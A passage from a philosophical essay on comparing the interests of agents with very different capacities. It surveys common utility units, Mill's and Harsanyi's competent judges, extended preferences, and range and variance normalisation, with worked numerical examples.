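We can give up one of the conditions, but doing so creates problems. A rule that ranks two options only when no agent would disagree avoids dictatorship, but it can't choose between A and B, because one agent gains from A and the other loses. If we drop the condition about small changes, the second agent can break ties, but any loss to the first, however small, still outweighs any gain to the second.

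Hedden and Nebel think the flaw is in the condition about rewriting scales. Suppose two lists give the length, width and height of some boxes, and every number in the first list is double the matching number in the second. The boxes in the first list might be twice as long, wide and tall, or they might be the same boxes measured in half-inches instead of inches. The numbers are the same either way, but only the second case is a mere change of scale. The two-agent argument treated (1, −1) and (*p*, −*q*) as descriptions of the same option. But they might be two options that affect the agents to different extents, and the freedom to choose units is no reason for a rule to treat two such options alike.

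Their remedy is to replace the numbers with the quantities themselves, just as we might speak of 5 kg instead of 5. A rule can then divide each agent's actual gain by a reference gain chosen for that agent, and add up the results. If an agent only ranks outcomes, the rule must first assign numbers to the ranking. Hedden and Nebel illustrate this with a rule that meets all the other conditions, though they don't recommend it.

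So the theorem does not rule out a sensible sum. But choosing the reference gains means choosing *k*, and someone still has to justify that choice. Hedden and Nebel also mention an argument for the condition they reject. Perhaps nobody could tell if everything at stake for one agent were twice as large, in which case we could know which ranking was correct only if the ranking did not depend on such differences. They consider this argument far more contentious than the idea that units are arbitrary. It is very close to Robbins's view, so a reader who accepts his view may also find the theorem convincing.

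### A unit outside both minds

Reference gains would be easier to justify if one change in the world could serve as the reference for both agents. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out when this is possible. They consider a family of changes, written φ*ₜ*, that add *t* units of something to an outcome. The something may be a good, a bundle of goods or a more abstract alteration. Adding zero units changes nothing, and adding *t* units and then *t*′ more is the same as adding *t* + *t*′ at once. The family is a unit for an agent's utility function *u* if

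*u*(φ*ₜ*(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*

for every outcome *x* and every amount *t* that can be added there. Two agents' utilities are comparable, in this sense, if the same family is a unit for both.

Suppose the small agent and the large agent share a room with *h* units of heat and *l* units of light. The small agent values a unit of heat as much as two units of light, while the large agent values a unit of light as much as three units of heat. If heat is the common unit, one more unit of heat raises each agent's utility by 1, so the small agent's utility is *h* + *l*/2 and the large agent's is *h* + 3*l*.

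Caradonna and Raines also give a test for whether a common unit exists. Under a mild regularity condition, one exists if and only if, at every outcome, some direction of change raises every agent's utility at a rate of exactly 1. In the shared room, the agents' gradients, which list how fast each agent's utility rises with heat and with light, are (1, ½) and (1, 3), so adding heat raises both utilities at a rate of 1. But if the two agents cared only about light, and one wanted more of it and the other less, no change could improve things for both, and they would have no common unit.

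The test also fails when two agents have identical preferences but we have written one agent's utilities in a smaller unit. The method therefore requires agents with the same preferences to gain equally from each unit of heat, even if one feels much more strongly about it than the other. Caradonna and Raines ask only when a planner can consistently treat different agents' utilities as amounts of the same thing, and they do not claim to measure what anyone feels.

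When a common unit does exist, a planner who meets four conditions must rank options by total utility. The ranking stays the same if everyone's unit changes by the same factor or the zero point of anyone's scale moves. The planner compares two options using only the agents' utilities under those options, prefers an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and ignores which agent is which. Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open, but here they are equal because the planner treats agents alike and measures all their utilities in one unit.

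The unit itself may not be unique, however. Light would serve just as well as heat in the shared room. The small agent's utility would then be 2*h* + *l* and the large agent's *h*/3 + *l*. Suppose an option adds one unit of heat and removes one unit of light:

| | Measured in heat | Measured in light |
|---|---|---|
| Small agent | +0.5 | +1 |
| Large agent | −2 | −0.67 |
| Total | −1.5 | +0.33 |

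The option does harm if we measure in heat and good if we measure in light. Both units pass the test, and so do many bundles of heat and light, including some that remove a little of one and add more of the other. By choosing the bundle, we can give the large agent any positive weight relative to the small one, so for two agents like these, requiring a common unit doesn't restrict *k*. Larger groups leave less freedom. Caradonna and Raines show that when the agents' preferences are varied enough, a limited set of parameters describes every admissible unit. Several units may still remain, and then economic or moral considerations have to decide among them.

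The choice of unit can also determine whether the planner adds utilities or multiplies them. Consider gambles over money, where each agent's utility runs from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. One admissible unit moves a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best, and with it the planner adds the utilities. Another multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by the same factor, and with it the planner multiplies them. Suppose an option raises the small agent's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers the large agent's from 0.8 to 0.5. The sum falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but the product rises from 0.08 to 0.10.

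Stating everyone's gains in the same currency is not enough to put them on a common scale. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households, two goods and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. A standard method values each household's situation by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be equally well off. By this method the first reform costs the households about 1.55 in total and the second about 1.31, so the second looks better. But these money values fail the gradient test. Utilities that pass it give losses of about 0.65 and 0.88, so the first reform is better.

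The theory may not apply to a very simple agent. It assumes that every agent has complete and consistent preferences over the same outcomes, that these outcomes vary in at least two respects, and that utility changes smoothly with no flat spots. The seed-chooser, whose preferences run in a circle, has no utility function to test. An agent that can distinguish only ten steps doesn't meet the assumptions either. If it notices light only in blocks of ten units, going from 42 to 44 makes no difference to it, but a unit must raise its utility by exactly *t* for every possible *t*, however small. We could draw a smooth curve through the steps, but many curves with different gradients would fit.

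The requirement of shared outcomes is easier to meet. The large agent may care about mathematical proofs that don't matter to the small one, as long as there is always something that each of them wants more or less of.

### A chain of small changes

A defender of comparison can imagine an exact duplicate of the large agent, in the same state and surroundings. A strict follower of Robbins has to say that we cannot compare even these two agents' pains, because no test would do so. But if feelings depend on how a mind is built and what is happening to it, nothing could make one pain worse than the other. The defender can then imagine changing the duplicate one tiny component at a time until it becomes the small agent. If the large and small agents are incomparable, it seems that a single tiny change must have made them so, which is hard to believe.

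The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing all of them does. The series could also continue from the small agent to a stone, which has no interests, so at some point the interests to be compared must disappear, suddenly or gradually. If tiny changes can add up to the loss of all interests, they might also add up to a loss of comparability. The argument is still a problem for a sceptic who believes that only minds of the same kind are comparable, because that sceptic has to account for the minds in between.

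Even if every mind in the series is comparable with its neighbours, we may be unable to compare the first with the last. Removing some of the neurons that produce pain will probably make a mind's pain less intense. If every change in the series lowers the intensity, the last mind's pain is less intense than the first's, though we may not know by how much. If we can measure the effect of every change, we can combine the effects into a ratio. But if some changes raise the intensity and others lower it, and we can't measure the effects, we can't tell which of the two minds has the more intense pain. Even two humans differ in so many ways that some of the differences probably raise the intensity and others lower it.

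Measurable effects cause trouble too if the measurements are slightly off. Suppose we judge that each change leaves the range the same, but each judgement could be wrong by 1%. Errors in the same direction would compound to a factor of more than 100 after 463 changes. We would estimate *k* at 1 when its true value could be above 100, which would make option A worse than B. Independent errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 20%, but a mistaken theory of what makes feelings intense could bias every step in the same direction. And if the 1% is a real gap in the facts rather than a measurement error, *k* itself may have no definite value within wide limits.

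Two chains between the same pair of minds might also give different answers. In Caradonna and Raines's theory, once an agent's utility function has a unit, every sequence of transfers between two outcomes adds up to the same total. But that result is about changes to outcomes, and no such theorem covers changes to minds. Suppose we first make the small agent faster and judge that this doubles its range, then let it represent more states and judge that this multiplies the range by 25. Then *k* is 50 and A is better. If we add the states first, we might judge that this multiplies the range by 40 and that the extra speed then multiplies it by 5. In that case *k* is 200 and B is better.

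Both chains lead to the same large agent, so if each judgement described a real ratio between two ranges, the totals would agree. They don't, so at least one of the four judgements must be wrong. But this reasoning assumes that every mind in the chain has a range on a common scale, which is what the chain was supposed to establish. A sceptic can accept each judgement as a sensible way to extend our comparisons to a slightly different mind, and say the totals disagree because the judgements never measured a single quantity.

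## Can the more capable agent judge for both?

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two experiences by the judgment of people who have had both. He held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all of these people decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought the same test settled questions of quantity, since only people who have felt two pains can tell which is more acute.

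He used the test to rank the pleasures of the intellect above those that humans share with animals. He claimed that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. If a pig disagreed, he said, that would be because it knew only its own kind of pleasure.

### A panel drawn from one side

Mill's judges have felt bodily pleasures only as humans feel them, so they don't know what those pleasures are like for a pig. A large agent might know more about a small agent's experience, because it may have enough capacity to run an exact copy of the small agent. But the small agent can't run a copy of the large one, so every competent judge would be a large agent. If those judges all shared a bias, a majority vote among them couldn't correct it.

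Mill's treatment of dissenters makes the test even more one-sided. Some people who know intellectual pleasures give them up for sensual ones, and Mill replied that these people had already lost the capacity for intellectual pleasure before they made that choice. By the same reasoning, we could dismiss any large agent that preferred the small agent's life. Mill also thought that a sense of dignity best explained why people refuse to become animals. Dignity may be a good reason for a human to stay human, but it isn't evidence of how much a pig enjoys its life.

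Mill also allowed for pleasures that competent judges would not give up for any quantity of another pleasure. If the large agent felt that way about the 1% of its range that it would lose under option A, no gain to the small agent could make up for the loss.

### Would you rather be this agent or that one?

Harsanyi asked judges to compare whole positions instead of single pleasures, by considering whether they would rather be one agent in one situation or another agent in another. He told them to imagine having the other person's tastes, education, social background, cultural values and psychological makeup as well as that person's circumstances (quoted in Adler 2014, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*). A judge's preferences between such positions are called extended preferences.

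If a judge also has preferences between gambles over these positions, we can work out a value for *k*. Suppose two judges rank the positions in the same order, and give a utility of 1 to being the large agent at its best and 0 to being the large agent at its worst:

| Position | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large agent at its best | 1 | 1 |
| Small agent at its best | 0.52 | 0.505 |
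| Small agent at its worst | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Large agent at its worst | 0 | 0 |
| Range ratio *k* | 50 | 200 |

The first judge thinks the small agent's whole range is worth 0.02 of the large agent's, so *k* is 50 and option A is better. The second thinks it is worth 0.005, so *k* is 200 and option B is better.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the general formula. They assume that a judge who imagines being an agent must rank that agent's outcomes as the agent does. If an outcome has utility *a* on the agent's own scale from 0 to 1, its utility for the judge is

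*a*(*v* − *w*) + *w*,

where *v* and *w* are the judge's utilities for being that agent at its best and at its worst. The agent's preferences determine *a*, but *v* and *w* come from the judge. The range ratio is the large agent's *v* − *w* divided by the small agent's.

Harsanyi expected judges to agree about these numbers. His similarity postulate says that once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on, two people will have much the same basic psychological reactions to the same situation. This is a reasonable assumption about humans, but once we allow for the differences between the large agent and the small one, they have almost nothing left in common.

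We could go further and allow for every difference, including capacity itself. The postulate would then be trivial, because the large agent, rebuilt as the small one, would react as the small one does. We still couldn't use it to work out how much that reaction matters compared with one of the large agent's own.

### Why judges may disagree

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) reconstructs a further argument Harsanyi gave for thinking that judges will agree. He held that preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and that the same causes would give anyone the same preferences. He thought that if one judge prefers a life of adventure and another a life of quiet contemplation, we must have left those causes out of our description of the two lives. Once we include them, both judges will rank the lives the same way.

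Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, objects that this confuses what shapes a judge's preferences with what the preferences are about. In one of his examples, a person cares more about comfort and less about excitement with age. At age *t*, with *c* units of comfort and *e* units of excitement, the person's utility is

*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

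Dividing by *t*/100 gives another utility function,

*V* = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*,

which ranks combinations of comfort and excitement in exactly the same way at any given age. With 60 units of comfort, 40 of excitement and natural logarithms, the two functions give these numbers:

| Age | *U* | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.89 | 7.78 |
| 60 | 3.93 | 6.55 |

*U* rises with age and *V* falls, so neither can show whether the person likes getting older. The same problem arises with computational capacity if it affects what an agent wants. One formula might give higher numbers to agents with more capacity, but that wouldn't show that they are better off, because another formula for the same preferences might give them lower numbers.

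A judge who can describe the causes of a preference is also still influenced by them. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because he values knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the reverse, and he doubts that either of them is irrational or misinformed. A large agent's preference for its own kind of life might likewise come from values it formed through its history.

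Broome also doubts that extended preferences measure well-being. Suppose the large agent would rather be itself at its worst than the small agent at its best. If preferences settled the matter, the small agent at its best would be worse off than the large agent at its worst just because the large agent preferred it. Broome finds it hard to believe that one of his own preferences could make one person better off than another. He is sure that people's well-being can be compared, but thinks the basis for comparison must lie outside preferences. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) treats this argument as a refutation of the view that all information about well-being comes from preferences.

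Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make sense. John can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus while knowing that he is neither, just as a sick person can prefer to be well. Their objection is to using such preferences as the basis of well-being, which can lead to a contradiction. Suppose both agents prefer light to darkness for themselves. Suppose also that every judge, including the two agents, would rather be the small agent in the dark than the large agent in the light, and would rather be the large agent in the dark than the small agent in the light. If we respect both the agents' own rankings and the judges' unanimous ones, we get a circle:

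- The small agent is better off in the light than in the dark.
- The small agent in the dark is better off than the large agent in the light.
- The large agent is better off in the light than in the dark.
- The large agent in the dark is better off than the small agent in the light.

This can happen even if every judge is consistent. The small agent, for example, could hold all these preferences if it would rather be the large agent in the dark than the large agent in the light. Greaves and Lederman describe a person with a similar attitude, Olga, who values academic life so much that she would rather live it even if she had a banker's preferences.

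We could rule out such attitudes by requiring rational, well-informed judges to follow the facts about who is better off. But if two such judges still disagreed about which of two positions was better, neither position could be better, because if one were, the judge who preferred the other would be mistaken. A single well-informed judge who thought education was bad for people would be enough to make a life with more education incomparable with an otherwise similar life with less.

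Requiring all rational judges to agree would avoid these gaps, but Greaves and Lederman think it makes the account circular. A judge's preferences would be rational because they matched the facts about well-being, and those facts would depend on what rational judges preferred.

### Judges who care about both agents

Adler tries to save extended preferences by changing how judges form them. On Harsanyi's account, a judge imagines taking on another agent's attributes. But the judge may be unable to acquire some of those attributes and remain the same individual, so it can't always fully put itself in the other's place. A judge may also prefer one life to another for moral reasons unrelated to anyone's well-being.

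Adler therefore replaces empathy, which requires imagining another's perspective, with sympathy, which requires only caring about them. A nurse can care about a newborn without being able to imagine being one. Sympathy could help when the capacity gap is large, because an agent of intermediate capacity might care about both agents even though it could not become either.

He doesn't expect all sympathetic judges to agree, and derives comparisons from many judges together. A cautious way to combine their judgments would be to accept only comparisons on which they all agree. If their estimates of *k* ran from 50 to 200, they would disagree about option A, which is better only if *k* is below 100. They would all favour A if the large agent lost 0.1% of its range instead of 1%, because the threshold would be 1,000, and all oppose it if the loss were 10%, because the threshold would be 10.

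Greaves and Lederman object that when Adler's judge compares two different agents, the judge forms a belief about which of them is better off rather than a preference. That belief can't also be what makes the agent better off. This objection matters most to someone who wants to explain all well-being in terms of preferences. A utilitarian with a different account of interests could still treat the judges' beliefs as evidence of who is better off, but would want to know what those beliefs were based on.

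### What a perfect copy reveals

The large agent's best evidence might be a perfect copy of the small one. The large agent could offer the copy every choice and gamble, resetting it after each answer so that earlier questions didn't affect later ones. If the small agent has a utility function, the large agent would learn the whole function, scaled from 0 to 1.

The copy still wouldn't reveal a unit that the two agents share, because its choices are consistent with any unit. Asking it to rate its best outcome wouldn't help, because ten out of ten would only place that outcome on the copy's own scale.

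The large agent might try connecting the copy to its own mind, so that it could feel what the copy feels and compare those experiences directly with its own. But someone would have to choose the strength of the connection. At one setting, moving the copy from its worst outcome to its best might change the large agent's experience by 2% of its range, which gives a *k* of 50. At a quarter of that strength, the change might be 0.5%, for a *k* of 200. If the connection only carries signals out of the copy, the copy runs identically at both settings, so we can't use its behaviour to determine which is right.

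Alternatively, the large agent could turn itself into the small agent for a while, change back and consult its memories. While it was small, it couldn't represent the large agent's life well enough to compare the two. Once it was large again, it would have to interpret memories from a mind that can distinguish only ten steps, and *k* would depend on how it did so. If it stretched those ten steps over its whole range, *k* would be 1. If it treated each as equal to one of its own million steps, *k* would be 100,000.

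The economist Prasanta Pattanaik thought that judges with perfect imagination could not disagree. He argued that a judge can experience another person's position only by becoming that person in imagination, and so must get the same utility from it. Greaves and Lederman reply that two people can imagine exactly the same thing and still rank it differently.

A hedonist could say that the small agent's pleasure has a definite intensity regardless of how the large agent judges it. If the large agent had a correct theory of how physical states produce feelings, it could perhaps calculate that intensity from the copy's states. But the comparison would then depend on the theory, with the copy only providing data for the calculation.

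Running the copy might also do harm. If the small agent has interests, an exact copy presumably does too. A test that puts the copy through its worst outcome would then add another loss to the utilitarian sum.

### If the small agent knew more

It might seem fairer to give the small agent more capacity and let it judge, since the large agent has to translate the small agent's experiences into its own terms. Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) seems to support this. It proposes that an agent's good is what the agent would want its actual self to want if it had full and vivid information about itself and its circumstances and reasoned without error.

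The idea works well for simple mistakes. Greaves and Lederman give the example of Ahmed, who prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly thinks he would otherwise miss his train. If he knew how long the journey took, he would prefer to leave at half past six. Similarly, the small agent might crawl toward a light that will dry it out, but want to stay in the shade if it understood the danger.

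Full information about whole lives is much harder to get. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel objects that one mind may be unable to know from the inside all the lives it could lead. For example, someone who remembers many ways of life can't also experience what it is like to have known only one. The judge could live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next, but it would eventually have to recall them all, and some memories might change how it viewed the others. Sobel also worries that a greatly improved self might regard its former condition much as we regard severe brain damage. If a small agent were enlarged and came to think this way, it might see little value in anything that happened to its original self.

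Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) questions why the original agent should accept the informed agent's verdict. Taking in so much information might require new abilities and traits, and the informed agent's wants might then reflect those traits instead of what is good for the original agent.

This is a serious problem for the small agent, which would need far more capacity to represent the large agent's life. Greaves and Lederman note that some theorists require informed preferences to keep the agent's fundamental values, while others allow information to change them. If the small agent gained the capacity but kept its values, and those values concerned only light, it would compare the two lives by how much light each contained and ignore everything else that mattered to the large agent. If its values changed, it might appreciate the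 large agent's life better, but its preferences would no longer be a reliable guide to what had been good for it when it was small.

Establishing that the enlarged agent is still the same individual doesn't help much. A child presumably remains the same person as an adult, but the adult's indifference to a lost toy doesn't show that the loss was trivial for the child. Greaves and Lederman suggest that we could divide a person whose fundamental preferences change into slices, each with its own preferences, and treat the slices as separate individuals. The small agent and its enlarged successor would then be two individuals, and to compare their interests we would again need a common scale for agents with very different capacities.

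## Can each agent's worst and best outcomes set the scale?

Perhaps we can compare the two agents without any judge. An agent with a utility function already has two landmarks of its own, its worst outcome and its best, and we can use them to fix its scale. If an outcome has utility *u* for the agent, and its worst and best outcomes have utilities min and max, the outcome's new utility is

(*u* − min) / (max − min).

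The result always lies between 0 and 1, whatever numbers we start from. On the fruit scale that put the coconut at 20 and the banana at 120, the strawberry's 90 becomes (90 − 20)/(120 − 20) = 0.7, the same as before we changed the unit. This method is called range normalisation, and the rule that adds up the normalised utilities is called relative utilitarianism.

Under this rule *k* is 1. Option A raises the small agent from 0 to 1 and lowers the large agent by 0.01, so the total rises by 0.99. A would still be the better option if it lowered the large agent by 98% of its range.

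### Why count every range equally?

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the rule by adding one premise to those of Harsanyi's theorem, which left the weights open. Under this premise, two gambles are equally good overall if two agents have opposite but equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by the change in an agent's chance of getting its best outcome instead of its worst. If one gamble gives the small agent an extra percentage point of chance at its best outcome, and another gives the large agent an extra point at its own, the two gambles must be equally good. This is possible only if both normalised utilities have the same weight.

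The argument depends on treating a percentage point as the same size for both agents. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgement, and they acknowledge that it treats individuals as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ. They cite Robbins, who thought the assumption of equal capacity rested on ethics, not science.

Other derivations make a similar assumption at a different point. Edi Karni's earlier version (1998) assumes that two agents are equally well off if each has the same chance of getting its best outcome and otherwise gets its worst. Uzi Segal's *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000) considers ways to divide a stock of goods, some or all of which may go unused. If each agent cares only about its own share, giving everything to one agent puts that agent at 1 and the rest at 0. If this is equally bad whichever agent gets everything,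 the weights must be equal.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that no rule can turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few modest-seeming conditions. One condition is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two. This rules out using the intensity of preferences, because we can measure how strongly an agent prefers one option to another only by asking about gambles involving other options. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting intensity count, and show that relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that meets them.

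There are also practical reasons to normalise. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares normalisation to giving each voter one vote, and points out that it stops agents from gaining by multiplying all their reported utilities. If the large agent claims that everything matters to it a thousand times as much, its range becomes a thousand times as wide, so its normalised utilities stay the same.

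Agents can still gain by misreporting how much they value the options in between. Suppose the small agent values three options at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the large agent values them at 0.5, 1 and 0. The second option wins by 1.8 to 1.5. If the small agent pretends to value the second option at 0.3, the first wins by 1.5 to 1.3. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) notes that every method of this kind leaves some incentive to lie.

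*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, distinguishes three interpretations of putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. The first is that everyone's range really is equally wide. The second is that fairness requires treating the ranges as equal, even if some are wider, so that nobody with enormously strong preferences can dominate. The third is that there is no fact about how the ranges compare, and the scale is a reasonable way to reach an agreement.

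Only the first claim would give us the value of *k*, and none of the derivations supports it. Hausman argued that a desire theorist has no other way to compare agents, but Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that preferences can be put on a common scale in several other ways. The appeal to fairness can conflict with utilitarianism. If *k* were 1,000, anyone who chose option A for fairness would be choosing less well-being. The appeal to agreement makes sense if *k* has no true value, but then the agents would need a reason to agree on this scale rather than another.

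### The slug and the galaxy

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong imagines a republic that spans a galaxy and commands its armies, fleets and factories. The republic meets a slug that crawls around a plant and may own one leaf. He argues that if we normalise their utilities and add them up, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production will go towards satisfying the slug.

How much the slug gets depends on what it wants. If each party's normalised utility is the square root of its share of production, the total is highest when each gets half. But if one leaf is all the slug could ever want, it reaches 1 with a single leaf, which leaves almost everything for the republic. The slug gets a large share only if it prefers very large amounts to smaller ones, and its limited capacity might prevent it from having such preferences. If it cared only about what it could notice, and couldn't tell a planet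 full of leaves from a galaxy full of them, it would need no more than the planet.

Armstrong objects that the powerful party wouldn't accept the result, and that the republic's preferences combine those of countless individuals, so it makes no sense to give it the same weight as one slug. The second objection applies even when nobody has power over anyone else, because a group's weight under range normalisation depends on how many agents we count in it.

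Suppose the large agent divides into *n* agents, each of which would lose 1% of its range under option A. The value of A is now

1 − *n*/100,

so B wins once there are more than 100 of them. If they merge again, A wins.

This isn't always a mistake. If each of the new agents has a life that can go well or badly, there are more interests at stake, and a utilitarian should count them all. But if they are parts of one system that all want the same thing for the same reason, dividing them may only change how we describe the system. We can't use range normalisation to decide between these cases, because we have to count the agents before we can apply it. That count may be hardest to settle for an agent with enough capacity to do many things at once.

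Karni and Weymark's theorem doesn't cover duplicates that agree about everything, because it requires that for each agent there are two gambles between which only that agent has a preference. The theorem still applies to copies that each care about their own share of the light, and it gives each copy a full unit of weight.

### Which outcomes belong in the range?

Two agents can get different weights because they differ over something nobody can affect. Suppose two small agents both like light, but the second also cares whether a distant star is red or blue, and cares nine times as much about that as about light. The difference between darkness and light is the first agent's whole range and only a tenth of the second's. If every hour of light is worth the same to an agent, we would do better to give one hour to the first than nine hours to the second. Yet the two agents would make the same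 choices about everything anyone can change.

The obvious solution is to count only attainable outcomes. In his 2018 post, Armstrong calculates each agent's expected utility under every policy the decision-maker could follow. The star adds the same amount under every policy, so it no longer affects the range.

But the outcomes an agent can reach depend on its capacity. Suppose the large agent discovers how to reach outcomes that make its range ten times as wide. The loss it would suffer under option A falls from 1% of its range to 0.1%, although the loss itself is the same. All its old interests now have a tenth of their former weight because it has become more capable.

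This can reverse a decision. Suppose option C raises the small agent by 5% of its range and lowers the large agent by 10% of its range. Before the discovery, C changes the total by 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so we should reject it. Afterwards, the same loss is only 1% of the large agent's range, so C changes the total by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 and we should accept it, even if nobody intends to bring about any of the new outcomes. Karni and Weymark concede that adding one new best outcome for a single person can reverse the ranking of two existing outcomes, and they call this arguably unsatisfactory. Because the discovery reduces the weight given to the large agent's interests, that agent would also have a reason to hide it or avoid making it.

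The utility function already allows for the fact that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so this is not a reason for the lower weight. If the large agent actually acquired its new goods and came to care less about its old ones, the loss from option A would become smaller on its own scale. In the example, the large agent has acquired nothing and cares about its old goods as much as before.

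We could instead include every conceivable outcome, so that the ranges don't change when an agent becomes more able. Dhillon and Mertens want something like this, a set of alternatives large enough to include each person's best and worst. But this brings back the problem of the star. We would also have to decide who must be able to conceive the outcomes, since the large agent can imagine far more than the small one. If we count every outcome that is logically possible, some ranges may have no limit. A large agent that valued each new mathematical proof as much as the last would have no best outcome, and the weight of each proof would shrink towards zero as we included longer lists of proofs.

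At the other extreme, we could include only the options in the decision at hand. If the only options are A and B, A might be best for the small agent and worst for the large one, and B the reverse. Each option then totals 1. The same tie occurs whenever two agents disagree about two options, however much each has at stake.

With more than two agents, this narrow version turns every choice between two options into a majority vote, because each agent gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other. Three agents can then produce the same circle as the seed-chooser's three sensors. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that any method that sets the scale afresh for each decision can produce such circles. They prefer to fix the scale once, using the average range over the sets of options that the decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each seemed before the decision-maker learned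 anything. They admit that this would be much harder to use, but they want a standard of correctness, not a practical procedure.

Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, propose measuring each agent's range over undominated outcomes only. An outcome is dominated if some other outcome, or a gamble between outcomes, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Adding a dominated outcome, such as a disaster that benefits nobody, therefore doesn't change anyone's weight. They report that Arrow called ordinary range normalisation "extremely unsatisfactory" because it lacks this property.

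This method can give the large agent much more weight. Suppose nothing the small agent wants would lower the large agent's utility by more than a tenth of its range, so that all the large agent's worse outcomes are dominated. The loss of 1% is now a tenth of the range that counts, and *k*, which still refers to the large agent's whole range, is 10. Gonczarowski and Segev accurately describe their unit as the size of the conflict over distribution. If the two agents' interests hardly conflict, the large agent's small sacrifices count heavily, whatever they are like for the large agent.

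| Outcomes that set the ranges | *k*, for the large agent's original range | Value of A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes in the original example | 1 | 0.99 |
| The same, after the large agent's range grows tenfold | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Undominated outcomes that span a tenth of the large agent's range | 10 | 0.9 |
| Only A and B | 100 | 0 |

The agents' preferences between the original outcomes are the same in every row. The value of *k* varies by a factor of 1,000 because we changed the list of outcomes, and we can't determine which list to use from the agents' utility functions.

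### Averages and spreads

Range normalisation depends only on the best and worst outcomes, not on how the others are distributed between them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think this gives too much influence to anyone who sorts outcomes into two grades. Their main example concerns moral theories, which raise the same problem as agents because each theory has its own scale of value. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. With range normalisation, the lie is as wrong on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so she must tell the truth.

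An agent with little capacity may be in a similar position to the second theory. If it can distinguish only ten steps between its worst and best outcomes, any change it notices is at least a tenth of its range, while a change the large agent notices may be only a millionth of its range.

Their alternative is to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of an agent's utilities from their mean. They want every agent, or every theory that seems equally likely, to have an "equal say". An agent's utilities can be represented as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. An agent that is indifferent between all the options lies on the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, and it has no influence on the total. The farther a point is from this line, the more influence the agent has. For a given number of options, the straight-line distance is proportional to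 the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so equal distances require equal variances.

Other ways to measure the distance lead to other rules. If we count only the largest gap between two options, we get range normalisation again. But the paper also gives a second argument for variance, based on how much an agent could expect to gain from a tiny increase in its weight if we knew nothing about the others' preferences. Measured in normalised units, that gain is the same for everyone only if the variances are equal. The authors tentatively prefer variance for these reasons, but they disagree with each other about whether an equal say has any bearing on how two scales really compare.

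In the running example, equalising variances may make little difference, even though the small agent has ten steps and the large agent has a million. If outcomes are spread evenly over each agent's steps, the standard deviation is about 0.32 of the small agent's range and 0.29 of the large agent's, which gives a *k* of about 1.1.

The result is different if the outcomes are spread unevenly. Suppose half of the possible outcomes are the small agent's worst and half are its best. For the large agent, nearly all are exactly in the middle of its range, and a fraction *f* of them are extreme, divided equally between its worst and its best. Its standard deviation is then √*f*/2, the small agent's is ½, and

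*k* = 1/√*f*.

If one outcome in 50 is extreme for the large agent, *k* is about 7 and A wins. If fewer than one in 10,000 are extreme, *k* is above 100 and B wins.

To apply this, we have to know how to count outcomes. Armstrong objects that variance changes when we list an option twice. Suppose two agents each rate three options at 0, ½ and 1, in different orders, and we add a duplicate of an option that one agent rates at ½ and the other at 1. The first agent's weight rises by about 17% relative to the second's, although nobody has a new choice. Giving each option a probability avoids this if the duplicates share the original's probability, but someone still has to choose the probabilities. The problem is worse when the agents differ in capacity, because the large agent may distinguish a million options where the small agent sees one.

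Armstrong also considers the gap between the best option and the average one. He likes this measure because he sees an agent's job as getting from what a random policy would achieve to what the best policy would. But it gives different weights to agents whose preferences are mirror images. Suppose one agent rates nine options out of ten at 1 and the last at 0, and another rates nine at 0 and the last at 1. The gap is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the first gets nine times as much weight. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord see no reason for this difference and reject the method.

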